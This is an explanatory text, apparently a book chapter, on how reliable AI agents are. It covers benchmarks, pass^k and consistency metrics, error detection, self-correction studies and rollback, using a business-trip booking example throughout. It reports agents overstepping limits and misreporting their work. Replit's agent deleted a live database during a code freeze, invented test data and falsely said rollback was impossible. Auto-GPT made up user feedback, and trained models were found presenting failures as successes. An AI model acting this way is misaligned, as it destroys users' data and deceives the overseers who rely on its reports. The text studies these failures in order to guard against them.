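Some later researchers have blamed the benchmark. *WebATLAS* (2025) takes the human score of 78% as a sign that many of the tasks cannot be performed, and uses WebArena-Lite, a quality-controlled subset of 165 tasks. The subset is probably a better test, but the human score is weak evidence that many tasks are impossible, because Zhou and colleagues found that half of the students' failures came from misreading the request or leaving part of it undone.

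*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that take some work to answer but have one short, checkable answer. One question is how many people a particular clinical trial on acne enrolled, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. The answer is 90, and the person who wrote the question took eight minutes to find it. Level 1 questions usually need no more than five steps, Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten, and Level 3 questions can need any number.

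| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Auto-GPT, running on GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |

Across all levels, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. Mialon and colleagues picked suitable plugins for each question by hand, which helped GPT-4's score. Auto-GPT had to choose its own tools and got about 5% of all the questions right. At Level 2, it scored lower than GPT-4 without tools and took longer than people, at 11.7 minutes compared with 10.5.

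The score of GPT-4 with plugins fell from Level 1 to Level 2 by about as much as the compounding formula predicts if Level 2 questions have twice as many steps (0.303² ≈ 0.09). Auto-GPT's score fell much further, which suggests that the number of steps was not the only problem.

The human score is slightly inflated too, because Mialon and colleagues repaired or removed questions on which their annotators disagreed, then calculated the score from the same annotators' answers to the remaining questions. The benchmark also doesn't test any action on a website beyond clicking, such as uploading a file or booking a meeting. A perfect score would therefore show that an agent could find the $420 flight, but not that it could be trusted to buy it. OSWorld, a later benchmark, is closer to office work because it gives agents a whole desktop computer with programs and files.

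Scores have since risen a great deal. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) covers 23 evaluations on 165 of GAIA's questions, using 14 models and two scaffolds. Claude Opus 4 came first with 64.8%, for a total of $665.89. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, scored 64.2% for $122.49, so the extra $543 bought about one more correct answer. Webwright's results on long web tasks also suggest that agents have improved, though they come from a benchmark other than WebArena.

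### How long a task an agent can do

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals first attempt each task, and METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times their successful attempts took. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and the agent usually works several times faster.

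According to emptysqua.re's *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*, the time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling about every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which probably reflects the faster pace of recent models.

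By 2026 the best agents were too capable for METR's test to measure precisely. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that the margin of error on Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. In May METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with much longer tasks. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) noted that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. The update also included more open-ended work, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America reports that METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful.

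Outside analysts broadly confirm the trend but not the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

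The agent may not book the business trip reliably, even though the trip would take a person perhaps half an hour to book, far less than these horizons. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and a 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent fails half the time.

The horizon is much shorter when the agent must succeed more often. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR's 80% horizon for it was only 25 minutes, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). If the chance of a fatal mistake were the same for every minute of a task, as in the compounding formula, the 80% horizon would be 44 minutes. GPT-5 therefore fails on short tasks more often than the formula implies.

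METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

A 50% success rate can also mean either that an agent succeeds about half the time on each task or that it always completes some tasks and always fails others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and gave mixed results on the rest.

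### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures to distinguish an agent that can do a task from one that does it reliably. When an agent runs the same task k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one run succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k because it tests customer-service agents, which have to treat every customer correctly.

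If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

If an agent books a trip correctly 60% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight independent runs succeeds (pass@8) is 99.9%, while the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 1.7%. Pass@8 is useful for writing code, where a programmer can test eight versions and keep one that works, but not for booking travel, since a traveller can't buy eight sets of tickets and keep the best.

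In practice the tester does not know p and has to estimate both measures from n runs, of which c succeeded. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimates for one task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose the agent succeeds in three out of five runs of a task, and k is 2. The five runs make ten pairs. Both runs succeed in three of the pairs, and at least one succeeds in nine, so pass^2 is 30% and pass@2 is 90%. The tester averages each measure over all the tasks.

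τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent has a set of company rules and tools for changing a database, and a second language model plays the customer. At the end, a program compares the database with the only correct result, and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail was about 25%.

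A pass^8 of 25% is low, but it is well above the roughly 2% (0.61⁸) that GPT-4o would have scored if it had a 61% chance of succeeding on every task. It must have been nearly certain to succeed on some tasks and much less likely on others.

Both measures remain in use, and they are easy to confuse. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a report on an agent for GAIA, names the at-least-once version as its main metric, though most of its results are averages for a single run. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the average success rate, so a result of 1 means the agent solves the same tasks every time. *CAST* (2026) applies pass^k to a version of τ-bench in which the simulated customers have different personalities.

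Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, proposed a direct measure of consistency, meaning how far repeated runs of the same task give the same outcome. If the agent succeeds on task t in a share pₜ of its runs, and there are T tasks, then

outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

The square comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)².

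Suppose two agents both average 60% over ten kinds of trip. The first always books the same six correctly and always fails on the other four. Each trip scores 1, since (2 × 1 − 1)² and (2 × 0 − 1)² are both 1, so the agent also scores 1. The second has a 60% chance of success on every trip, so it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. The first agent is much easier to use because its builder can find the four trips that fail and fix them or have the agent refuse them. The sales manager using the second agent has to check every booking.

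The score is too high when there are few runs, because an erratic agent can look steady by luck. With five runs per task, the second agent would score about 0.23 on average. An agent that always fails also gets a perfect consistency score, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

### Fifteen models and five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models answered 165 questions from GAIA and carried out 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but Cuadron and colleagues had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of them.

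Each agent attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. At that setting, differences between runs came from other sources, such as rounding differences in the provider's computers.

They also changed the conditions:

- GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of every instruction.
- Tool calls failed at random with a probability of 0.2, for example through login errors.
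- Tools returned the same data in different formats or under different names.
- After each task, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded.

The robustness score was the agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its normal success rate, with a maximum of 1. An overall reliability score combined robustness, consistency, and how well the agent's confidence predicted its results.

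Over the two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, whose open-ended questions give agents more ways to fail. Outcome consistency remained low for every model. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and their computing use varied widely, especially on GAIA.

Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or formats changed. They had more trouble when the instruction was reworded. The newest models handled rewording modestly better, but the differences between models remained large. An agent that can deal with a broken flight search might still fail because the user wrote "get me home Wednesday night" instead of the test's "return on Wednesday evening".

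The models' confidence became more accurate on average, so tasks they gave an 80% chance of success came closer to succeeding 80% of the time. But on GAIA, newer models were no better than earlier ones at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and some of the newest were worse. An agent that uses its confidence to decide when to ask the user depends on this ability.

Newer models also broke fewer of the airline's rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models, which is a concern for agents allowed to spend a company's money.

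A lower consistency score can reflect an improvement. An old model that failed a hard question five times out of five was perfectly consistent, while a newer one that gets it right three times out of five scores 0.04, although any user would prefer it. This may partly explain why small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models also vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Either way, the newer models still fall well short of doing the same job correctly every time.

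They also argue that improvements in models will not automatically make them reliable. A model that was always right would be perfectly consistent, but current models are not close to that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder ones. Two models with the same accuracy can also differ in how well people can predict where they will fail.

The study has limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. It used two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and other scaffolds might give different results. A language model judged the rule violations. A temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The 26 airline tasks are a small sample for drawing conclusions about any one model.

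### A test for the trip assistant

The designer can borrow most of this for the business trip. As in WebArena, the test should run on copies of the travel site, calendar, inbox and expense software, and a program should reset them before every run. A second program then checks that there is exactly one booking, that it costs no more than $500 and gets the traveler to Chicago in time for the meeting, and that the expense report has the right amount and receipt.

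The program should also read the log of actions. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can break a rule, for example by acting without the customer's confirmation, and still leave the database in the correct state.

It makes sense to test the parts first, starting each from a correct state. If the agent finds a suitable flight in 96% of runs, buys it in 94%, updates the calendar in 99% and files the expenses in 97%, multiplying these rates gives about 87% for the whole trip. If complete runs succeed much less often than that, the problem probably lies between the parts. For example, the agent may no longer have the fare when it reaches the expense form.

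For the whole task, the designer might write 40 different trips and run each five times. A few should be impossible, with no flight under $500, so that the correct result is to stop and tell the user. Suppose the results are:

- 30 trips succeed five times out of five.
- 6 trips succeed three times out of five.
- 4 trips never succeed.

The success rate is 168 out of 200, or 84%. The pass^5 is 75%, because 30 of the 40 trips succeeded every time. Outcome consistency is (30 × 1 + 6 × 0.04 + 4 × 1) / 40 ≈ 0.86. The four trips that always fail are the best place to start, since they may well share a cause, such as a change of time zone. The six trips with mixed results are harder to diagnose, and the designer will have to compare successful and failed runs of the same trip.

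Next, the designer repeats the runs with each request worded in five ways, including the short, careless ways people type. If success falls from 84% to 76%, prompt robustness is 76 / 84 ≈ 0.90. In another set of runs, the designer makes one tool call in five fail. The most important failure to include is a purchase that succeeds but whose confirmation is lost, because an agent that simply tries again will buy a second ticket.

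The pass mark depends on what the failures cost. Suppose a successful run saves the sales manager $25 worth of time, a run that stops without buying anything wastes $5, and a wrong, non-refundable ticket costs $420. With 84% success, 14% harmless stops and 2% wrong tickets, the average run is worth

0.84 × $25 − 0.14 × $5 − 0.02 × $420 = $11.90

If 10% of runs stop harmlessly and 6% buy the wrong ticket, the success rate is still 84%, but the average run loses $4.70. The agent breaks even when it buys the wrong ticket in about 4.9% of runs. The test should therefore have a separate pass mark for wrong purchases, and a cautious company offering the product would set it well below the break-even rate, perhaps at 1%.

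Showing that an agent meets such a target takes many runs. An agent that makes a wrong purchase in 1% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs without one (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So 300 runs without a wrong purchase give only about 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and the 200 runs above are too few to give that much.

The agent can have a much lower pass mark on the expense report if it only writes a draft, which the sales manager checks before submitting. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but is unacceptable working alone.

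A pass applies only to the versions that the designer tested. While Mialon and colleagues were testing GPT-4 in 2023, plugins often changed or disappeared from OpenAI's store. The designer should repeat the test after any change to the model or the scaffold, and at regular intervals, because the travel site can change without notice.

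## Detecting mistakes and recovering from them

Testing shows how often an agent fails, but it doesn't help when a particular run is going wrong. A real business trip has no known correct result to compare against, so the scaffold has to find mistakes by checking the log, its record of every action and result, or the bookings and expense report themselves. The agent then has to fix each mistake before it disrupts later steps or costs money. The agents of 2023 had few ways to do either, although many of their errors were obvious to anyone who read the log.

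### Five kinds of error

Agents sometimes chose the wrong tool. One searched Google for a file that was on its user's disk. In an agent like Auto-GPT, the log would show a `google` command with a file name as its argument. The model gets no error message, because a search engine returns something for almost any query. A few lines of code in the scaffold can catch this mistake by checking whether the argument matches the name of a file the agent can open. If it does, the scaffold refuses the search and names the right command. The trip assistant would make the same mistake if it searched the web for a receipt that was in the inbox.

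Endless repetition was more expensive. Imbue left an agent working on a puzzle overnight, and it got stuck in a loop and ran up several thousand dollars in computing bills. A log on the blog Thought Eddies shows a smaller case, in which Auto-GPT was looking for a healthy recipe. It asked a question about a page on the Food Network site, was told that the text did not provide an answer, and searched the same site several more times.

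*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used a simple detector that flagged a run if the agent took the same action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions in all. The repetition test would stop the recipe search, but it would miss BabyAGI's failure with the Windows guides because the text varied slightly each time. To catch that failure, the scaffold has to measure progress, for instance by counting finished guides.

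Auto-GPT invented a result when it reported feedback from imaginary test users, having contacted nobody. The log contains no tool result to support such a claim. The scaffold can require numbers to match their source, so that the agent can enter $420 in the expense form only if $420 also appears in the receipt. Claims in free text are harder to check, but the scaffold can at least look for an action that could have produced them.

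An agent can also lose track of its goal. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On AutoGPT* that the program tended to get distracted or confused. This error is the hardest to find in a log, because each step may look sensible on its own. Keeping the user's instruction word for word in every prompt helps, since a summary may drop part of it. The scaffold can also start by turning the instruction into a list of conditions to check at the end: arrive in Chicago before the meeting, be home on Wednesday evening, spend no more than $500, and file the expenses.

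Finally, agents mistook failed actions for successful ones. Shinn and colleagues often found this in ALFWorld, the text game about household chores. An agent would act as if it had picked up an object when it had not, take many more actions on that basis, and be unable to find its mistake. In the log, this mistake appears as an error or an empty reply followed immediately by a thought that assumes success.

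In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on nine public benchmarks and recorded 177,700 tool replies, of which 24,510, or about 14%, were errors. At that rate, if errors were independent, a run of five tool calls would have a 52% chance of including at least one. The rate on live services may well be different, but designers should expect errors in ordinary runs.

### Checking, retrying and stopping

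The best general check is to look at the state of the system after each important action. After the agent clicks "Confirm purchase", the scaffold opens the list of bookings and checks that there is exactly one new trip with the right dates and price. This takes an extra call, but it catches a failed purchase, a double purchase or a wrong date, regardless of the model's own report. Automated tests do the same job in programming.

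If the check finds a failure, the agent can try again. Repeating a search is harmless, but before repeating a purchase, the agent must find out whether the first attempt went through. Some services let a program attach a unique number to a request. If the same number arrives twice, the service treats the second request as a copy and charges the card only once.

Retries work well against temporary faults. If each flight search has an independent 20% chance of failing, three in a row will all fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Retrying doesn't help when the cause is lasting, such as an airline that doesn't fly the route. After two identical failures, the agent should change something, perhaps the website, the airport or the departure time. If the changed plan also fails, the agent should hand the task back to the user, with a list of what it has done, what remains and anything half-finished,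 such as a seat on hold.

Some failing runs will get past every check, so the scaffold also needs limits on steps, time and money. A step limit stops a fast loop. A time limit stops a run that is stuck waiting for a page to load, which a step limit would miss because the agent is taking no steps. A spending limit is needed because steps differ in price, and later ones tend to cost more as the prompt gets longer.

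In 2023 Jina AI, a company that makes AI search tools, put the cost of an Auto-GPT step at $0.288 and said that a small task commonly took about 50 steps, or $14.40. If the business trip needs 40 steps on the screen, a limit of 80 steps leaves plenty of room to fix mistakes. At Jina AI's price, that limit would cap the bill at about $23, nearly all of the $25 in time that a successful run was assumed to save.

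These limits have to be in the scaffold's code, because an instruction in the prompt to stop after 80 steps depends on the same model that is stuck. In *An infinite loop error when debugging*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, one user posted a log in which the agent repeated the same thought about using the correct format for an edit, word for word. Another user was busy with something else while the agent looped for around 20 minutes and made 400 requests, which cost $12 and would have cost $288 over eight hours at the same rate.

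The problem has continued with later models. *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) is a Semafor technology editor's account of asking OpenAI's Codex to revive an ambitious project before a trip to Europe. The agent reviewed the same data over and over on a home computer that he was not checking. He had never set a limit on automatic top-ups, and OpenAI charged him $5 at a time, more than 20 times on some days, for a total of just under $500.

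### What repairs do to the success rate

Under the basic compounding formula, any wrong step ruins the run. Now suppose that the agent or the scaffold catches and repairs a share r of the wrong steps. The chance that a step goes wrong and stays wrong is then (1 − p)(1 − r), and the chance of finishing n steps is

P(success) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, recovering from 80% of its mistakes lowers the failure rate per step from 5% to 1% (0.05 × 0.2) and raises the success rate on a 20-step task from 36% to 82%.

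| Share of errors repaired | 12 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 36% | 13% |
| 50% | 74% | 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 89% | 82% | 67% |
| 95% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

An agent that repairs four in five of its errors does as well as one that makes one-fifth as many. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the basic formula to give the longest task that an agent can finish with probability s, which is about ln(s) / ln(p) steps, where p is the success rate per step. For s = 0.5, that is roughly 14 steps at 95% per step and 69 steps at 99%. Repairing 80% of errors raises the rate from 95% to 99%, so the agent can finish tasks about five times as long.

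A repair rate of 80% is hard to reach, though. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. If each stage succeeds 80% of the time, r is 0.8³, or about 51%. For r to reach 80%, each stage must succeed about 93% of the time. The paper also found that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. It suggests that strong models make fewer easy mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to fix. If so, switching to a better model may raise p but lower r.

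Checks can also do harm. Suppose that a check leads the agent to change a share f of its correct steps into wrong ones. The chance that a step ends up right is then

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)r

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and a check repairs 80% of its errors, false alarms that spoil 2% of the correct steps reduce the success rate on a 20-step task from 82% to 56%. If the check spoils more than about 4.2% of the correct steps, the agent would do better without it. A more accurate agent can tolerate fewer false alarms because it has more correct steps to spoil and fewer errors to repair.

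### Whether a model can find its own mistakes

Reflexion was the best-known attempt of 2023 to have an agent learn from its failures without retraining the model. One model acts, an evaluator judges the attempt, and another model writes a short note on what went wrong. The scaffold then resets the task and adds the note to the prompt for the next attempt. In ALFWorld, the scaffold kept the last three notes.

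Shinn and colleagues tested the agent on 134 ALFWorld tasks, using the repeat detector as the evaluator. With its notes, the agent solved 130 of them over 12 rounds of attempts. An agent that got the same resets but wrote no notes stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round, and in 22% of its tasks it was still acting on things that had not happened.

The result is less impressive for a travel agent than it looks. It counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, much as pass@12 does, and that measure doesn't suit bookings. The game also signalled when a task was complete. In Reflexion's tests on HotpotQA questions, a program compared each answer with the correct one and told the agent whether to try again.

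Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed how much self-correction depended on outside feedback about whether an answer was right. They had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. When they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right, GPT-4's score on school maths problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without the key, it fell to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Only 4.5% of GPT-4's first answers were wrong, so changing a few correct answers to wrong ones was enough to lower its score.

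GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after it was asked to review its answers once. Huang and colleagues thought the request pushed the model towards another option, and many of the wrong options were plausible. They tried several wordings of the request with two other models, but none of the wordings raised the scores.

They also tested a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticised one another's answers. After two rounds, which took nine responses, the copies got 83.0% of the maths problems right. Taking the most common of nine separate answers gave 88.2%. The debate did better than a single answer, which scored 76.7%, but apparently because it pooled several attempts rather than because of the criticism.

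The study covered only questions that a model answers from its own knowledge, without tools. An agent gets new information after nearly every action, so the study doesn't show that agents can't recover from mistakes. It does suggest that telling an agent to check its work is of little use unless the agent has something to check against.

Newer models do better, mainly where an answer is easy to verify. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several kinds of task, again without outside feedback. One was a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. When the models reviewed their answers to this puzzle, they corrected an average of 66% of the errors, and none changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to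 wrong.

On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 11% correctly. On a second look, it changed 11% of all its answers from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong, losing more than three-quarters of its original correct answers. The score still rose to 13.5% because there were so many wrong answers to change, but a gain that small could be chance.

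An agent booking a trip can usefully recheck whether the plane lands before the meeting and whether the fare is under $500. But if it reconsiders whether an early flight is worth the lost sleep, it may just swap one defensible choice for another.

A model can also appear to correct a mistake without fixing it, so the word "corrected" in a log is not evidence that it did. *FoE* (2026) describes "fake correction" in Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons in text before answering. When the researchers inserted a message signalling an error, the model sometimes reworded the passage but kept the same faulty logic. This was most common in the alternative solutions it wrote after its first one.

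### Training by trial and reward

Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) traces early agents' trouble recovering from mistakes to how developers trained the models. A model that learns to predict human text learns by imitation. Around 2009 Stephane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a program to imitate his play in a racing game. Ross was a good driver and stayed near the middle of the track, so the program saw few examples of steering back from the edge. When it drifted slightly, it was in an unfamiliar position, made a larger mistake, and soon drove off the track.

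Ross's solution was to let the program drive while he recorded what he would have done at each moment. This gave the program examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, and after a few laps it stayed on the road. People cannot supply such corrections for everything a language model might do. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes many attempts at a task, a program scores the outcomes, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. If some successful attempts include a mistake and a recovery, the model learns from those too. AI companies put much more of their computing power into reinforcement learning during 2024, and agents that could complete long programming tasks began to appear in the second half of that year.

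Sinha and colleagues found direct evidence of the drift that Ross described. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then showed them one word per turn and asked for a running total of the numbers. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of the group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

To find out why, they planted false totals in the earlier turns of the conversation. The more false totals they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though each new step was no harder. Larger models handled long conversations better, but not conversations that contained errors. The compounding formula doesn't account for this effect because it keeps p the same after an error.

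Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same even when every earlier total was wrong. The training may have led them to work toward the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in earlier turns. These models also had no access to their earlier reasoning, which could explain the result too, and Sinha and colleagues could not separate the two causes. Deleting the earlier turns helped ordinary models as well. This suggests that after a failure, the scaffold can simply return to the last state it has verified and give the model a short note about the problem instead of the whole record of failed attempts.

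Researchers now train models specifically to recover from mistakes. Dong and colleagues built 557 practice environments in which tools failed at random, with the kinds of error they had found on the benchmarks. When an agent went wrong, they restored the environment to the moment before its first mistake, added a hint about the right response, and let the agent continue. If it then completed the task, they kept the continuation as a training example but removed the hint, so that the model would learn to recover unaided. In other examples, the agent started the task again or received a correction from a simulated user. The resulting model, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), beat others of similar size on tests with unreliable tools and users, but it scored only 29.1 on one of them.

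Rewarding a model for success does not by itself teach it to admit failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times with the same method on puzzles that require a sum reaching a target number, rewarding it only for solving them. The finished models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles but varied more widely in how often they admitted failure, from 26% to 90% of the cases they failed. They presented a wrong answer as correct in 9% to 28% of their failures, and for a larger model with 7 billion parameters, the range was 2% to 59%.

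These models were far smaller than those in commercial agents, and most had learned beforehand to report failures, so the percentages may not carry over. Restarting the training from the same halfway point and changing only the later random choices produced models that admitted anywhere from 11% to 88% of their failures. With similar instability in a commercial agent, a developer could release an update that completes just as many bookings as the old version but conceals more of the failed ones. Feng and colleagues made the results more consistent by penalising the model when its behaviour on failed answers moved away from what it had been before the training. In the small model, this somewhat reduced accuracy on the puzzles.

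### Imbue's approach

Imbue argued in 2023 that the main obstacle to useful agents was reasoning, including the ability to deal with uncertainty, drop hypotheses that fail and know when to change approach. An agent that keeps repeating the same search lacks these abilities.

Soon after the company's funding round, its chief executive, Kanjun Qiu, discussed its agents in Latent Space's *Why AI Agents Don't Work (yet)*. "The agents don't work," she said, except for those with very small jobs, such as changing the colour of a button. She said an agent that wrote software tests went off course "all the time".

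Part of Imbue's answer was to generate training data that showed particular habits of reasoning. Qiu's example was noticing confusion, then going back to ask what the original claim was and whether the evidence supports it. Later research on self-correction supports Imbue's choice of code as its testing ground, since models correct their work best when they have something definite to check it against.

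Imbue's engineers also had models criticise themselves and one another. Qiu said that combining many such techniques got them "really far", but that the result was still unreliable and the prompts became messy. Huang and colleagues' experiment with debate also suggests that having models criticise one another is not enough to make them reliable. A critic is more likely to help if it has information that the first model lacked, such as the results of a test.

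The most distinctive part of Qiu's plan was an interface that would let users open the trace, the record of the agent's reasoning and actions, change something in it and see what the agent did next. They could also fork a run by copying it at some point and trying a different continuation. In the business trip example, the sales manager might see at step 3 that the agent had chosen a flight landing half an hour before the meeting. She could change the latest arrival time and restart from there, keeping the work on the calendar and the search. She would have to do this before the purchase at step 7, because copying the run would not undo it.

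Qiu compared the task ahead to the move from analogue to digital computers. Small errors build up from one part of an analogue machine to the next, whereas digital circuits correct them along the way. In the formula's terms, Imbue wanted to raise r as well as p.

The company was less far-sighted about reinforcement learning. It had trained agents by trial and reward in a virtual world called Avalon, where they learned to climb and open complicated doors but not to plan. Qiu concluded that pure reinforcement learning was a poor way to teach planning and reasoning. That may be right for an agent that starts from nothing, but the big advance of 2024 came from applying reinforcement learning to language models that had already learned a great deal by imitation, which gave the training something to build on.

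### Undoing the agent's actions

When a mistake gets through, the next defence is to reverse it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's files or data at a particular moment, and rollback returns them to that state. With a staged change, the agent edits a separate copy, and the original stays unchanged until someone applies the edit. Examples include a draft expense report and an unpaid basket of flights.

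In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using an agent made by Replit, a service that lets people with little experience build software by describing it. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent deleted his live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It had also made up test results and data.

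Lemkin had in effect asked for staged changes. SFist (2025) reported that his instructions told the agent to always show proposed changes before making them. But these instructions were only text in a prompt, and the software let the agent make changes without showing them first.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY quoted his later finding that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually, but in either case the data still existed. The agent's false claim was arguably the more dangerous of the two errors, since a user who believed it might have given up on the data. A recovery screen should show the available checkpoints without going through the model.

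Lemkin also asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, as Tom's Hardware noted, rated the disaster at 95 out of 100. Such replies are poor evidence about the cause, because a model generates them afterwards in the same way as any other text, and this model had just been wrong about the rollback.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes within days. Replit began separating the database that developers experiment on from the one that customers use, and promised better rollback. It was also working on a planning-only mode, in which a user can discuss changes with the agent but the agent can't alter the live program. The software would then enforce Lemkin's instruction.

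Rolling back can also remove things the user wants to keep. Replit's rollback covers the user's edits, the agent's edits, changes to the database and the agent's conversation, according to a company description quoted by The Stack. Going back to Monday's checkpoint to undo a mistake on Wednesday therefore also discards Tuesday's good work. In a live database, it could erase orders that customers placed in the meantime. Frequent checkpoints reduce the loss. Removing the conversation has an advantage, given Sinha and colleagues' findings about errors in the context, but the agent also loses any record of what went wrong and may repeat the mistake. The user can reduce that risk by adding a note about the mistake before restarting.

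A checkpoint also covers only the systems that someone has arranged to save. A few days after Lemkin's loss, Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, a user who was only trying it out, as Vanlightly recounts in an essay on cleaning up after AI. When an agent works on a personal computer, the scaffold can copy a folder before the agent touches it, or move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them and empty that folder a month later.

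Some actions can't be undone. The agent can delete a calendar entry or withdraw an expense report, but once it has emailed the client, it can only send a correction. How far it can reverse a flight booking depends on the fare. The designer should put every check that bears on the purchase before step 7 and postpone anything that can wait, such as telling the client the arrival time, until the booking itself has been checked.

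Another option is to buy a refundable ticket. In the earlier example, the agent bought a wrong $420 ticket in 2% of runs, an average loss of $8.40 per trip. If the ticket were fully refundable and the sales manager noticed 80% of the mistakes in time, the average loss would fall to $1.68. A refundable fare is therefore worth at most $6.72 extra per trip as protection against the agent's errors. Airlines usually charge far more than that, so it is cheaper to catch the mistake before the agent pays.

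## Deciding when to ask the user

A user once asked Lindy's assistant to lengthen one meeting, and it lengthened about a dozen. A user can change a calendar back, but the other guests may already have seen the new times. Asking "Lengthen 12 meetings?" first could have prevented the mistake, but the user would probably have said yes to a vaguer question such as "Update your calendar?"

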